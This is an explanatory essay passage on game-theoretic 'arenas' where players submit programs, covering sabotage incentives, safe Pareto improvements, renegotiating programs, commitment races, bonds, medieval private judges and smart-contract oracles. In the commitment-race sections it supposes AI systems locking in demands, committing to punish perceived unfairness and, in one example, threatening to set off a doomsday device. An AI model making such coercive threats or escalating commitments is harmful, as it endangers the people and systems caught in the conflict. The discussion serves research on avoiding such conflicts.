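If neither player has another offer and no further talks are possible, both rules give each player 1. The rules differ when a player can get more than 1 outside the arena.

### How each rule changes the incentive to cooperate

Suppose B has submitted CliqueBot. Under enforced defection, A gets 2 by submitting a copy and 1 by defecting. Under release, defecting instead gets A the value of its position outside the arena, a, so A gains 2 − a by cooperating, rather than 1. If a is above 2, cooperation is no longer an equilibrium. B's program cannot prevent release, because it has to defect against defectors to avoid exploitation. Either player can therefore trigger release alone by defecting.

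Release also affects programs that sometimes cooperate without checking. Grounded FairBot cooperates with a defector with probability e, so a defector gets 3e + a(1 − e). This is no more than 2 if

e ≤ (2 − a)/(3 − a).

With a = 1, the limit is still 1/2. With a = 1.7, it falls to about 0.23, so a program that was safe under enforced defection may, under release, give the other player a reason to defect.

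On the other hand, release makes it safer to enter the arena. Suppose A must give up its outside offer of 2.2 if the arena enforces defection, but can keep it open if the arena releases the players. A and B have agreed on the deal that gives A 2.35 and B 1.3, but their programs fail by accident with probability d. Under enforced defection, A expects 2.35(1 − d) + d, which is at least 2.2 only if d is below about 0.11. Under release, A expects at least 2.2 whatever d is, because it can still take the outside offer if the programs fail.

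### When a player gains by wrecking the arena

Now suppose neither player has an outside offer, but A is the better negotiator. If the arena releases them, A expects new talks to give A 2.4 and B 1.2 with probability s. These are the payoffs when B always cooperates and A defects 40% of the time. If the talks fail, both play the base game and get 1. Release is then worth

2.4s + 1(1 − s) = 1 + 1.4s

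to A, and 1 + 0.2s to B. A gains by wrecking the arena if 1 + 1.4s is above 2, which means that s is above 1/1.4, or about 0.71.

For example, if s is 0.8, A expects 2.12 from release and B expects 1.16. A gains 0.12 by submitting DefectBot, and B loses 0.84.

A's estimate, s, may be wrong. B may be just as confident of winning the talks, in which case both players wreck the arena. They cannot both get 2.4, because the payoffs never total more than 4. If neither gives way, each ends up with 1.

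### Finding out why the programs defected

Some mutual defections have causes other than sabotage. The adjudicator can narrow down the cause by rerunning the programs without changing the real result. Asking each player to submit a sealed statement of the deal they want before the arena opens can also help.

| Cause | What the adjudicator would find |
|---|---|
| Real disagreement | No deal gives both players at least their BATNAs, or a program defects against every opponent |
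| Incompatible code | The sealed statements name the same deal, and each program cooperates with its own copy but not with the other program |
| Too small a proof budget | The programs cooperate when they have a higher limit on proof length |
| Rival ideas of fairness | Each program cooperates with its own copy, but the sealed statements name different deals |

These tests can give misleading results. Two CupodBots cooperate when their proof limit is very low and defect when it is high, so a higher limit would hide their authors' intention to cooperate. A program may also defect against its own copy because its author made a mistake.

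Sabotage is harder to detect, because A can disguise it as an accident. If A submits CliqueBot with one extra space, the two players seem to have wanted the same deal, and the adjudicator finds only a trivial difference between their files. Rules that treat accidents more leniently than deliberate defection will encourage saboteurs to use this disguise. It is therefore better to catch faults in a trial run before the binding one, and then to apply a fallback that does not depend on the players' motives.

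### Comparing the remedies

Enforced defection removes A's reason to wreck the arena, since A then gets 1 instead of 2. But it also leaves each player with 1 after an honest mistake. And it requires an adjudicator who will refuse to reopen the case, because once the programs have failed, both players would rather switch to mutual cooperation than have the arena defect for them. If A expects the adjudicator to grant a joint request to reopen it, enforced defection works like release.

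A bar on later talks has the same effect if the adjudicator can enforce it, which is difficult when the players can meet in private. A fee can discourage a player from wrecking the arena while still allowing talks after an honest failure. If each player must pay 0.4 to reopen talks, A gets at most 2.4 − 0.4 = 2 by wrecking the arena, even if it is certain to win the talks. B gains at most 0.2 from such talks, so it would probably refuse to pay. After an honest failure, two players who expect to agree on mutual cooperation would both pay, and each would end up with 1.6.

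Resubmission lets players repair their programs, but it helps only if the arena reports what went wrong, because unchanged files would fail again. Resubmission also lets A sabotage the first round and use the break to press for 2.4. If B refuses, A can still submit a cooperative program in the second round and get 2, so A loses nothing by trying.

One way to prevent this is to allow a single resubmission with probability r, and otherwise enforce the defection. A then gets at most

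2.4r + 1(1 − r) = 1 + 1.4r

by wrecking the first round, which is no more than 2 if r is at most 0.71. With r = 0.7, players who fail by accident still get a second chance seven times in ten.

The arena could also include a better offer for A. If s is 0.8, A needs 2.12 to be as well off as under release. The players can provide this by letting A defect 12% of the time, which leaves B with 2 − 2(0.12) = 1.76. If B can transfer 0.12 to A instead, B keeps 1.88. Either way, B does much better than the 1.16 it expects after release. But A then gains by exaggerating its chances in the talks, just as it would gain by inventing an outside offer.

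The table compares these remedies for s = 0.8. Each cell with two numbers lists A's payoff before B's.

| Fallback | A's payoff from wrecking the arena | Result if A does what pays best | Result after an honest failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release | 2.12 | 2.12, 1.16 | 2.12, 1.16 |
| Enforced defection | 1 | 2, 2 | 1, 1 |
| Release, with a fee of 0.4 each for talks | At most 1.72 | 2, 2 | 1.6, 1.6 if they then agree to cooperate |
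| One resubmission, allowed 70% of the time | At most 1.98 | 2, 2 | 1.7, 1.7 if any second attempt works |
| Release, with a better offer for A in the arena | 2.12 | 2.12, 1.76 | 2.12, 1.16 |

For players with no outside offers, random resubmission is a good default because it deters sabotage while harming honest players less than enforced defection does. A player with a valuable outside offer will probably insist on release, so the others should make sure the deal inside the arena is worth more to that player than leaving.

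### Safe Pareto improvements

Another approach makes failure less harmful without changing how hard the players bargain. In *Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing*, Oesterheld and Conitzer study players who hand a game to representatives, such as hired negotiators or software. The players trust their representatives' judgement but cannot predict their actions or even assign probabilities to them.

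In the main example, two countries both want a desert that contains oil. Each tells a commission to decide whether to demand the desert and whether to send an army. Sending an army is the better choice whatever the other country does, so both commissions will send one. If both also demand the desert, the countries go to war.

The countries can instead instruct their commissions not to raise armies, and to act as if a clash of unarmed demands were as bad as war. The commissions then face a game with the same structure as before, so they should make the same choices. A commission that would have yielded still yields, and if both would have demanded the desert and gone to war, they now both make unarmed demands and nobody dies.

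A new set of instructions is a safe Pareto improvement if every player is certain to do at least as well as under the original instructions. In the desert example, this relies on assuming that representatives never choose a strictly dominated action and would play the same way if such actions were unavailable. It also relies on assuming that they play two games the same way if the games differ only in their labels and the scale of their payoffs.

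Neither country should follow the new instructions alone, since the other could then send an army. So each submits a program that gives its representative the new instructions if the other program is identical, and otherwise demands the desert with an army. Oesterheld and Conitzer prove that every safe Pareto improvement can be the outcome of a program equilibrium if the original instructions guarantee each player at least their threat point.

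The same idea works in Chicken if the arena controls the cars. Suppose both representatives play the mixed equilibrium, each going straight half the time, which gives their owners 1.5 on average. The owners agree that when both representatives choose to go straight, the arena will make both cars swerve, which gives each owner 2 instead of 0. The representatives still get 0 in that case, so they have no reason to behave differently. The four equally likely outcomes then give an owner 2, 3, 1 and 2, for an average of 2.

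Under this arrangement, however, player 1 can gain by secretly telling its representative always to go straight. Player 1 then gets 3 or 2 with equal probability, for an average of 2.5, while player 2's average falls to 1.5. The arena therefore has to check the representatives' pay and instructions as well as their choices. *Promises Made, Promises Kept* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2025) examines commitments that others can verify only after the fact. It finds that deciding whether a safe Pareto improvement exists is computationally easy in some settings and hard in others.

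### Programs that renegotiate

Players who do have beliefs about each other's programs can build the improvement into the programs themselves. DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé (2025), in *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games*, give each player a default program and a second step that comes into play if the defaults produce a bad result:

```
RenegotiationBot(opponent):
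    if opponent is not a renegotiation program:
        return default(opponent)
    outcome = result when the two defaults play each other
    if both programs propose the same improvement on outcome:
        return my action in that improvement
    else:
        return my action in outcome
```

In one example, two AI assistants must schedule a meeting for their players. Slot 1 gives the players payoffs of 3 and 1, slot 2 gives them 1 and 3, and slot 3 gives them 1 each. If the assistants choose different slots, no meeting happens and both players get 0. Each player may expect the other to yield to a firm demand, and so submit a program that always insists on that player's favourite slot. If both do this, both get 0. If both programs also propose slot 3 as a remedy for any clash, each player gets 1.

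But the players may propose different remedies, which brings back the original problem. DiGiovanni and colleagues therefore let each program announce a set of improvements it would accept, and this set can depend on the other program. If the sets overlap, a rule known in advance picks an efficient outcome from the overlap. Otherwise, the default result stands.

With this method, each player can secure at least their lowest payoff from any efficient outcome, meaning one where nobody can do better without somebody else doing worse. Macé, DiGiovanni and Clifton, in *Individually incentivized safe Pareto improvements in open-source bargaining*, describe this as the player's least preferred trade. In the scheduling game and in Chicken, this payoff is 1 for each player, compared with 0 for a clash or a crash.

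In the prisoner's dilemma, this minimum doesn't help. The outcome in which A gets 3 and B gets 0 is efficient, because any change that helps B hurts A. B's guaranteed minimum is therefore 0, which is less than the 1 B gets from mutual defection. Two programs will still reach mutual cooperation if both propose it as an improvement on mutual defection, but nothing guarantees that they will propose it. Renegotiation is therefore most valuable when failure is worse for a player than giving in completely, as in a war.

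### What renegotiation requires players to believe

DiGiovanni and colleagues don't assume that the players are in a Nash equilibrium. Each player only has to choose the best program given what they believe about the other's, and these beliefs may be wrong. The guarantee requires two beliefs in particular:

- Nobody punishes a program for being willing to renegotiate. If the other side's program does not renegotiate, it responds to a renegotiation program exactly as it would to that program's default.
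- Nobody punishes a program for accepting certain additional outcomes. These outcomes leave the accepting player at least as well off as before, and give the other player no more than the larger of their current payoff and their guaranteed minimum. The other program may respond by accepting some of these outcomes too, but not by withdrawing any it already accepted.

The second belief is plausible because the additional outcomes don't reward player 2 for bargaining harder. If player 1 also offered outcomes that were much better for player 2, player 2 would have a reason to reject player 1's favourite outcome and wait for those.

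Given these beliefs, a player never loses by accepting the additional outcomes, but may not gain either. The guarantee therefore also assumes that indifferent players accept more outcomes.

More rounds of renegotiation do not raise the guaranteed minimum. If each player believes that the other will concede almost everything in the last round, each makes only tiny concessions while waiting. DiGiovanni and colleagues prove that the players can improve on the result in every round and still finish barely above the minimum.

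DiGiovanni describes a flaw in this method in *CLR's Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda* (2026), a plan for the Center on Long-Term Risk, which studies conflict between AI systems. A program that adds the extra outcomes offers them to any opponent that uses the same renegotiation procedure, however aggressively that opponent bargains, so the opponent has little to lose by demanding more. The program should instead make the offer only if the opponent has not raised its demands. DiGiovanni thinks this repair is straightforward but has not yet confirmed it formally.

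A related problem is that players who know a failed negotiation will hurt them less may decide, before writing their programs, to start with higher demands. One remedy is for each player to make the same demands whether or not the other agrees to renegotiate. A stricter one is for each to make the demands they would have made if they had known in advance that the other would refuse. DiGiovanni considers it an open question which remedy the other side should require. To check either, the other side has to know what a player would have done in circumstances that never arose, which is possible with readable code but difficult with human negotiators.

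### Accepting unfair demands some of the time

Renegotiation limits the damage from a clash, but a player still needs a way to respond to an unfair demand. Suppose A and B must divide 100, and both get nothing if they don't agree. B thinks 50 each is fair, but A demands 60. If B always accepts, A has an incentive to demand 60, but if B always refuses, both may end up with nothing.

In *Cooperating with agents with different ideas of fairness, while resisting exploitation*, Yudkowsky (2013) proposed accepting an unfair bargain only if the other side also does worse than it would under a fair one. He later achieved this by having the agent accept unfair demands only with some probability. If B accepts A's demand for 60 with probability p, A expects 60p, which is less than the fair 50 when p is below 5/6. With p = 0.8, A expects 48 and B expects 32. A would do better by asking for 50, and B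 does better than by always refusing.

Now suppose both players demand 60, and each sincerely believes that 60 is its fair share. Two programs that never yield would leave both players with nothing. Instead, let each program yield with probability p and take the 40 that the other offers. Each player thinks the other deserves 40, so 60p must be below 40, and p must be below 2/3. With p = 0.65, the possible results are:

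| | B insists on 60 | B yields |
|---|---|---|
| **A insists on 60** | 0, 0 (12%) | 60, 40 (23%) |
| **A yields** | 40, 60 (23%) | 40, 40 (42%) |

Each player expects about 39.7. Against this program, a player who never yielded would expect 60 × 0.65 = 39, and one who always yielded would get 40, so insisting on 60 gains nothing. On average, about a fifth of the pot is wasted.

When both players yield, 20 remains unclaimed, and the arena should not divide it between them. If it did, each player would expect about 43.9, more than the 40 from yielding immediately, so players would then gain by inflating their claims.

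Yudkowsky's original version used a series of smaller deals instead of chance. Each player starts with the deal it considers fair, then lists others that are progressively worse for both sides. In the example, the players might settle on 39 each. One commenter on his post suggested giving each player what the other thinks is fair, which would be 40 each. Another objected that a player's claim would then affect only the other's payoff, so nothing would stop a spiteful player from claiming more. A small penalty for every step away from fairness solves this.

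The calculation also has to include what A gets if B refuses. If this is f instead of 0, A expects 60p + f(1 − p), and B should keep p below

(50 − f)/(60 − f).

With f = 30, the limit falls from 5/6 to 2/3. If f is 50 or more, a demand of 60 is profitable at any positive probability of acceptance.

B can use the same method to protect the arena from sabotage. A wrecks it because B is likely to accept 1.2 in later talks. If B accepts with probability 0.7, A expects 1 + 1.4(0.7) = 1.98 from release, which is less than the 2 from cooperating. This policy lowers B's expected payoff from release only slightly, from 1.2 to 1.14. But B has to commit to it before A submits a program, because B gains by accepting once the talks begin. B's refusal must also be final. If A could make the demand twice, B would accept at least once with probability 0.91, and A would gain from wrecking the arena.

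### Commitment races and disputes about fairness

All these methods require someone to commit to a response, which creates an incentive to commit first. *The Commitment Races problem* (Kokotajlo, 2019) compares this to the game of Chicken, where the first driver to throw out the steering wheel wins, but both crash if they do it at the same time. Players who fear that others will commit first may commit before thinking it through.

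Kokotajlo describes two AI systems that each resolve to punish unfair demands but measure fairness differently. One uses the Nash bargaining solution, which maximises the product of the players' gains over what they would get without a deal. The other uses the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution, which gives each player the same fraction of the largest gain that player could get. When the two systems meet, each treats the other's reasonable request as bullying, and their commitments to punish it lead to war.

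The two standards also give different results in the arena. If s is 0.5, release is worth 1.7 to A and 1.1 to B. If A defects with some probability and B always cooperates, the Nash solution gives A about 2.08 and B 1.85, while the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution gives them about 2.14 and 1.72. Both players would prefer either deal to release. But if A's program accepts no less than 2.14 and B's accepts no less than 1.85, the arena returns mutual defection.

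Kokotajlo argues that even intelligent players who foresee this may not wait, because each gains by committing before the others do, although all would benefit from learning more first. He is not certain that the problem is serious. Threats and costly fights are fairly rare among people today, but he thinks software could make commitments that are more credible and harder to undo.

An arena can keep players from racing to submit first by sealing every program until all are in, but a player can still make a binding public promise beforehand to submit only a program that demands 2.4. B can reduce this problem by accepting unfair demands with the same fixed probability whether A makes them early or late. A then gains nothing by hurrying if A knows B's policy before committing, but otherwise the two may still clash.

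Making commitments conditional does not fully solve this. DiGiovanni considers two AI systems that each lock in a demand for 60% of a resource before they can verify what the other has done. Each could promise to withdraw its demand if the other has made an incompatible one. But a system that expects the other to withdraw can exploit this by demanding more, so both may prefer to keep their demands. *Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* (2025) proposes that a superintelligent AI could avoid the problem by committing before it simulates the other side. Its author later found a potentially fatal flaw in this argument, and now suggests only that the scheme could stop a small overlap between demands from escalating into disaster.

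Renegotiation can reduce the damage from a clash even when the players never agree on what is fair. In another of DiGiovanni's examples, two AI systems submit programs to a central server to negotiate over the values of a more powerful successor. One demands a 50% share. The other demands 80% and threatens to set off a doomsday device if refused. Neither program will lower its demand, but they can avoid the worst outcome if both propose that a failed negotiation should lead to a contest without doomsday devices. This works only if neither side has already committed to carrying out its threat whatever the other proposes, so an arena should ask players to agree on this fallback before they set their demands.

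## Giving the arena's result force

Each of these remedies, like an ordinary result, needs somebody who can carry out the arena's decisions. Tennenholtz left this job out of his model. The computer that runs the programs doesn't need the authority to carry out their choices, and he noted that research on computation in games usually makes the same separation.

In the prisoner's dilemma, a player's payoff is always 1 higher from defecting than from cooperating, so a player gains 1 by ignoring an order to cooperate and loses 1 by ignoring an order to defect. An arena therefore has enough force if disobeying an order to cooperate carries a penalty of at least 1.

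### Two people in a room

In 2023, users of the forum LessWrong discussed whether people could use such an arena in practice. The discussion began with the post *Four levels of understanding decision theory*, which argues that two people may understand exactly why they should cooperate and still be unable to do so reliably. Each would have to predict the other's decision and make their own decision process readable. According to the post, people can rarely do this, and when they do cooperate, it is often out of friendliness or a sense of honour.

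Vladimir Nesov, a regular contributor to the forum, replied that people don't need to read each other's minds. Each can submit PrudentBot and commit to respecting the arena's result. The programs then read each other, and each person only has to make that commitment credible. In some settings, the arena can remove the choice to ignore the result.

The reply to Nesov was that other parts of the setup still had to do the hard work. The programs do the predicting, the arena makes them readable, and the programmers supply the theory. Two people locked in a room with a real prisoner's dilemma, without a computer, arena or adjudicator, might still be unable to cooperate reliably. Another objection was that arenas are "kind of toy examples", since people who can let programs decide a high-stakes dilemma for them could probably have cooperated anyway. Nesov answered that protocols become real once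 they have authority to enact their results. He thought it worth replacing negotiations with them wherever negotiations end badly for everyone. If both players defected, they would fall back on their BATNAs.

The claim about the room is correct for the game as defined, because understanding the theory doesn't change the payoffs. Many people would cooperate anyway, but only because they care about something the payoff table leaves out, and a stranger can't count on their caring about it. Nesov's proposal is consistent with the claim because it gives the two people an arena.

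The "toy" objection is partly right, because the players need some binding device before the arena can help them. If they only promise to respect the result, a player can gain 1 by breaking the promise, and they face the original dilemma again. But with a binding device and no arena, they still might not cooperate. Committing to cooperate whatever happens risks getting 0, while committing to PrudentBot's output guarantees at least 1 against any opponent. The second commitment is much easier to accept without trusting the other player. The same device can also serve many pairs of strangers, who would otherwise have to arrange each deal separately.

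Nesov also argued that an arena's users don't need to understand decision theory, though he noted that a person who doesn't might submit a foolish program. Against PrudentBot, a player who submits CooperateBot gets 0, and one who submits DefectBot leaves both players with 1. An arena for the general public should therefore offer a tested program as the default.

### An adjudicator as a shared computation

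Nesov has also described an adjudicator more generally, as a computation that runs over time. He says that two agents have agreed on it when both act on its results. He calls any such computation a contract, using the word more broadly than for the payment agreements discussed earlier. He defines an adjudicator as a contract that is itself an agent and can take account of the situations of those it serves.

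Under this arrangement, the two sides can know everything about the adjudicator while knowing little about each other. For example, two companies can keep their internal plans secret and still both read a short published rule.

The agents must also commit to the computation before they know its result. Suppose the adjudicator will toss a fair coin and order one player to defect and the other to cooperate. Before the toss, each player expects (3 + 0)/2 = 1.5, more than the 1 from mutual defection. After the toss, the player told to cooperate gets 0 by obeying and 1 by disobeying. If both players wait for the result before deciding whether to obey, the loser always disobeys and the agreement gains them nothing. Nesov therefore treats the choice of contract as the real decision, and he suggests that following contracts with unknown results should also prevent commitment races. But players could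 still race to propose an adjudicator that favours them.

This account explains what the players should commit to, but they still need a reason to keep the commitment.

### What a working arena needs

The economist Leonid Hurwicz raised Tennenholtz's caveat in a more general form in his Nobel lecture, *But Who Will Guard the Guardians?* (2007). Some economists call a Nash equilibrium self-enforcing because no player gains by changing strategy alone. Hurwicz objected that this reasoning considers only legal strategies, meaning those the rules allow. He said players are really in a "true game" that also includes illegal strategies. Enforcement succeeds if the illegal strategies are less attractive than the legal ones. Carrying out the rules also takes money, information and legal authority.

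A working arena has to close off the profitable illegal strategies in its own true game. This leads to five conditions:

- The submission binds the real action. Otherwise, a player can submit CliqueBot, wait for the arena to announce mutual cooperation, and then defect for 3.
- No important move remains outside the arena. In Tennenholtz's example of two computer owners, one might open their disk as ordered and then slow the connection until the space is useless. If undoing cooperation in this way costs k, the player gains 1 − k, so the arena has to cover every such move that costs less than 1.
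- Somebody can check what the players did, unless the arena carries out the actions itself.
- The rules are fixed before anyone submits. Suppose two identical programs both return "cooperate", but one finishes a second late. If the adjudicator can choose the rule for late programs afterwards, it could count this one as a defection. The late program's author would then get 3 and the other player 0.
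- The adjudicator has more to lose than to gain by cheating.

### How large a bond has to be

If the arena cannot control the players' actions, it can ask each of them to deposit a bond, B, and take it from anyone who disobeys. Let d be the probability that a player who ignores an order to cooperate loses the bond. Disobeying gains 1 and costs dB on average, so the bond deters it if

dB ≥ 1.

Like the contract payments described earlier, the bond must be larger when detection is weaker. A bond of 1 is enough if the arena always catches disobedience, but it must be at least 10 if the arena catches one case in ten. Unlike with those payments, nobody has to collect the money from an unwilling player, because the arena already holds it, but the players must have it in advance.

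The adjudicator may also take a bond by mistake. Let w be the probability that a player who obeyed loses it. When the other player cooperates, obeying is worth 2 − wB and disobeying 3 − dB, so the condition becomes

(d − w)B ≥ 1.

A player who could get 1 outside the arena will join only if 2 − wB is at least 1. Both conditions can hold only if d is at least 2w, meaning that the arena must be at least twice as likely to take the bond from a defector as from a cooperator.

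| d | w | Smallest bond that deters | Honest player's expected payoff with that bond |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| 0.5 | 0.05 | 2.2 | 1.89 |
| 0.5 | 0.2 | 3.3 | 1.33 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 4 | 1 |
| 0.1 | 0.05 | 20 | 1 |

Giving a forfeited bond to the victim rewards false accusations as well as true ones. If the victim gets nothing, accusations are more trustworthy, but fewer victims will bother to make them.

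The bond also affects the adjudicator's incentive to be honest. A player who plans to disobey and bribe the adjudicator will pay at most 1, which is all that disobeying can gain them. But a player who has already been caught would pay up to B to keep the bond, and an adjudicator who threatens an honest player with a false finding could demand about as much.

Suppose the adjudicator earns a fee t for each case and would lose all future business if it were caught taking a bribe. If each case is worth δ times as much to it as the one before, its future fees are worth δt/(1 − δ). With a fee of 0.1 and a bond of 2, these fees outweigh a bribe as large as the bond only if δ is at least about 0.95. If bribes are discovered only half the time, the future fees have to be worth 4. They also have to be worth 4 if the adjudicator could steal both players' bonds. Better detection is therefore preferable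 to a larger bond, which deters the players but gives the adjudicator more reason to cheat.

### The Law Merchant: a judge who cannot force anyone to pay

Some adjudicators hold no bond and cannot punish. In medieval Europe, merchants developed their own commercial code, the Law Merchant, and brought disputes to private judges. Merchants at the Champagne fairs in the twelfth and thirteenth centuries often came from far away, and a cheat could leave before the victim noticed. *The Role of Institutions in the Revival of Trade* (Milgrom, North and Weingast, 1990) uses a model to explain how a judge's ruling could still matter.

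Each trade in the model is a prisoner's dilemma. Lowering the payoffs used here by 1 makes a failed trade worth 0. Honest trade then gives each side 1, while a lone cheater gets 2 and the victim gets −1. Traders never meet the same partner twice. If they know nothing about a new partner's past, everybody cheats. If they knew everyone's record, they could boycott cheats and trade honestly, but keeping everybody informed would be expensive in a large community.

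The judge provides the necessary information more cheaply. Each round of trade has six steps:

1. Each trader may pay Q to ask the judge whether either of them has an unpaid judgement.
2. The two trade, and each is honest or cheats.
3. A victim may complain at a cost of C, but only if they paid for a query in step 1.
4. If the complaint is valid, the judge orders the cheat to pay the victim J.
5. The cheat pays or refuses. Paying costs the cheat f(J), which is at least J, because merchants may lose value when they transfer wealth over long distances.
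6. The judge records any unpaid judgement permanently.

Traders with clean records make the query, and trade honestly if their partner has also queried and has a clean record. Otherwise they cheat, which in practice means refusing to trade. Victims complain, and cheats pay what they owe. Working backwards from the last decision, Milgrom and colleagues show that nobody gains by departing from this behaviour.

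A cheat pays the judgement because refusing would end all future honest trade. Each future trade is worth 1 − Q, so if a trader values the next trade at δ times the present one, the whole future is worth (1 − Q)δ/(1 − δ). The cheat pays if f(J) is no more than this. A victim complains if J is at least C. Cheating gains 1 and costs f(J), so traders are honest if f(J) is at least 1. Traders also pay for the query, because somebody who doesn't has no right to complain and will meet a partner who cheats. Together, these conditions give

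(1 − Q)δ/(1 − δ) ≥ f(J) ≥ max(1, f(C)).

The requirement that f(J) be at least 1 comes from the same calculation as the bond, with detection certain. The trader's future business serves as the bond, and the judge's record determines who loses it.

If a query costs 0.1, a complaint costs 0.5 and nothing is lost in transfers, the system works for any δ above about 0.53. Milgrom and colleagues also give an example with the same payoffs and much higher costs, where a query uses up half the profit from an honest trade and half of any payment is lost in transfer. A δ of 0.67 is still enough. In another example, cheating earns seven times as much as honest trade and a complaint costs three times the profit from a trade. The system works there with a δ of 0.9. In all these cases, nobody cheats in equilibrium, so nobody has to complain or pay damages. The only running cost is Q for each trader in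 each round.

### Bribing the judge

Milgrom and colleagues then drop the assumption that the judge is honest. Suppose the judge threatens to report a false unpaid judgement unless a trader pays a bribe. A trader who pays once can expect the judge to demand 2 − Q every time after that, which is everything the trader could make by cheating. Future trade is then worth nothing to the trader, whose best option is to pay the bribe, cheat the present partner and ignore the judgement, for a gain of 2 − Q minus the bribe.

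A trader who refuses instead skips one round and earns 1 − Q in each later one. Refusing is the better choice, however small the bribe, if

2 − Q ≤ (1 − Q)δ/(1 − δ).

With a query cost of 0.1, this holds if δ is at least about 0.68. The judge expects the refusal and doesn't make the threat, since making it would only lose the judge the query fee. The victim doesn't need to warn anyone else, because the judge has a continuing relationship with each trader.

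The proof covers only this kind of bribe. Milgrom and colleagues thought the hardest case was a trader who has an unpaid judgement and pays the judge to hide it, and they left this problem open. That trader could then cheat a new partner and gain up to 1.9, some of which would go to the judge. An arena could publish its list of unpaid judgements, so that hiding one would require changing a public record. But traders could then read the list without paying, so the judge would need another source of income.

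The historical evidence for private judges is weaker than one might expect from the model. Edwards and Ogilvie (2012), in *What Lessons for Economic Development Can We Draw from the Champagne Fairs?*, found that public institutions enforced contracts at the fairs. The model's logic doesn't depend on the fairs, but they are poor evidence that an arena can work without public enforcement.

An adjudicator without power must also consider what the players could get by fighting. Ferejohn, Ginsburg and Holden (2020), in *Arbitration in Anarchy*, list three requirements for arbitration without a state: both sides must want to submit the dispute, both must prefer the settlement to resuming the fight, and the arbitrator must have a reason to do the work. In their model, players can pay to become strong before they compete for a prize. More players do so when arbitration is available, because it makes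 contesting the prize cheaper. The authors could not establish whether arbitration makes fights more or less likely overall. An arena that bases its result on the players' BATNAs may similarly encourage them to spend money on better threats.

### Who guards the adjudicator

If a dishonest adjudicator needs a guard, the guard may need one too, and so on without end. Hurwicz took this problem from the Roman poet Juvenal and described several ways to stop the regress. Some devices need no guard, such as spikes that slash the tyres of drivers who leave a car park by the wrong exit. Some officials have ethical standards that rule out corruption, and Hurwicz called those with the power to discipline others "intervenors". Voters can remove supervisors who tolerate bribery. Ambition can also lead officials to act against corruption. In one of Hurwicz's examples, senior officials set up a sting against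 a corrupt agency, which advanced their careers and protected them from blame.

Guards can also watch one another in a circle. Guard 1 watches the treasure, guard 2 watches guard 1, guard 3 watches guard 2, and guard 1 watches guard 3. Hurwicz noted that this works if watching is enough to keep each guard honest. It would fail if all three agreed to share the treasure.

In an arena for programs, the players can do much to guard against a dishonest adjudicator. If the adjudicator publishes the programs, the rules and any random numbers after the match, anyone can run the programs again and check the result. The victim of a false result has a strong reason to do so, because a false result can reduce a cooperator's payoff from 2 to 0. A rerun proves that the adjudicator lied but doesn't compensate the victim, so the adjudicator should post a bond of its own with a third party who has no stake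 in the case.

A rerun can check only the programs' outputs. If two computer owners disagree about whether one of them opened a disk, the arena still needs a witness or measuring device that both trust.

### Smart contracts as automatic enforcement

For arenas that deal in money, smart contracts are the closest thing to Hurwicz's tyre spikes. They run on a blockchain, a shared record that many computers maintain together, and whoever publishes one normally cannot change it afterwards. *Smart contracts and reaction-function games* (Gudmundsson and Hougaard, 2025) outlines an arena of this kind. Each player publishes a contract that states how they will react to the others' actions, and deposits the most they might have to pay. A coordinating contract then finds a set of actions consistent with all the reactions, makes the payments and returns the rest of the deposits.

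Their reactions depend on the other player's action rather than code, so a player in the prisoner's dilemma has only four options: always cooperate, always defect, do the same as the other, or do the opposite. Doing the same is safe, since it yields a payoff of 2 against a cooperator and 1 against a defector. Two players who choose it are in equilibrium. If one switches to "always defect", both defect and that player's payoff falls from 2 to 1.

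If both players' rules say "do the same as the other player", mutual cooperation and mutual defection both satisfy them, as in Howard's difficulty with conditional strategies. Gudmundsson and Hougaard assume that the players will get the outcome both prefer. A real coordinating contract would need a rule for choosing between the outcomes, such as Heitzig's, which selects the largest contributions that fit everyone's terms.

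All of this works well if cooperating means sending money or digital tokens, because the contract can do that itself. It is not enough for Hume's farmers, since a smart contract cannot detect whether one of them helped with the harvest. *Design and Evaluation of Multi-Agent AI Oracle Systems for Prediction Market Resolution* (2026) explains that this is because every computer in the network has to repeat the contract's calculation and get the same answer. A request to an outside website could return different answers at different times.

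An oracle is a service that reports outside facts to smart contracts. If the arena relies on one to report the players' actions, the oracle becomes part of the adjudicator and has to be trustworthy too. In 2022, attackers took more than $400 million from blockchain-based financial services in 41 attacks that manipulated oracles.

In one common design, somebody posts a bond along with a claim about the facts. *Resolution Is Not Settlement, Part I* (2026) describes UMA's oracle, which accepts the claim if nobody disputes it during a waiting period and settles disputes by a vote. UMA weights each vote by the number of tokens the voter holds. According to *Accord* (2026), one participant with about 25% of the voting power changed the outcome of a $7 million market on the prediction site Polymarket in March 2025. Such an oracle is safe for an arena only if controlling the vote costs more than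 the players could win by controlling it.

Kleros uses juries drawn by lot. Each appeal doubles the number of jurors and adds one, which makes bribery more expensive. Over three appeals, a jury of 3 would grow to 7, 15 and then 31, and the number of jurors needed for a majority would rise from 2 to 16.

Automatic enforcement also applies to mistakes in the code. In June 2016, an attacker took about $60 million worth of the digital currency ether from an investment fund called The DAO. Landis and Schwartzbach (2023), in *Side Contract Commitment Attacks on Blockchains*, attribute the loss to a difference between what the fund's smart contract was supposed to do and what its code allowed. Ethereum's community changed the blockchain's software to put this right, and the blockchain split in two as a result. So a community of users can sometimes overrule code that seemed final. That may be a useful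 safeguard, but players can't rely on strangers to agree on such a rescue for an ordinary dispute.

### The advantage of committing first

Even a smart contract that works perfectly can produce a one-sided result if one player commits before the others. In *Game theory on the blockchain*, Hall-Andersen and Schwartzbach (2021) model a smart contract as a way for a player to rule out some of their own future moves. Committing first is never a disadvantage in their model, since a player can always publish a contract that rules out nothing.

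*Which Games are Unaffected by Absolute Commitments?* (Landis and Schwartzbach, 2023) gives a simple example. Player 2 has a coin and can give it to player 1 or keep it. Player 1 can then start a nuclear war that destroys them both. Without commitments, player 2 keeps the coin, because player 1 would never carry out a threat to start the war. But if player 1 can first publish a contract that automatically starts the war unless player 1 receives the coin, player 2 hands it over.

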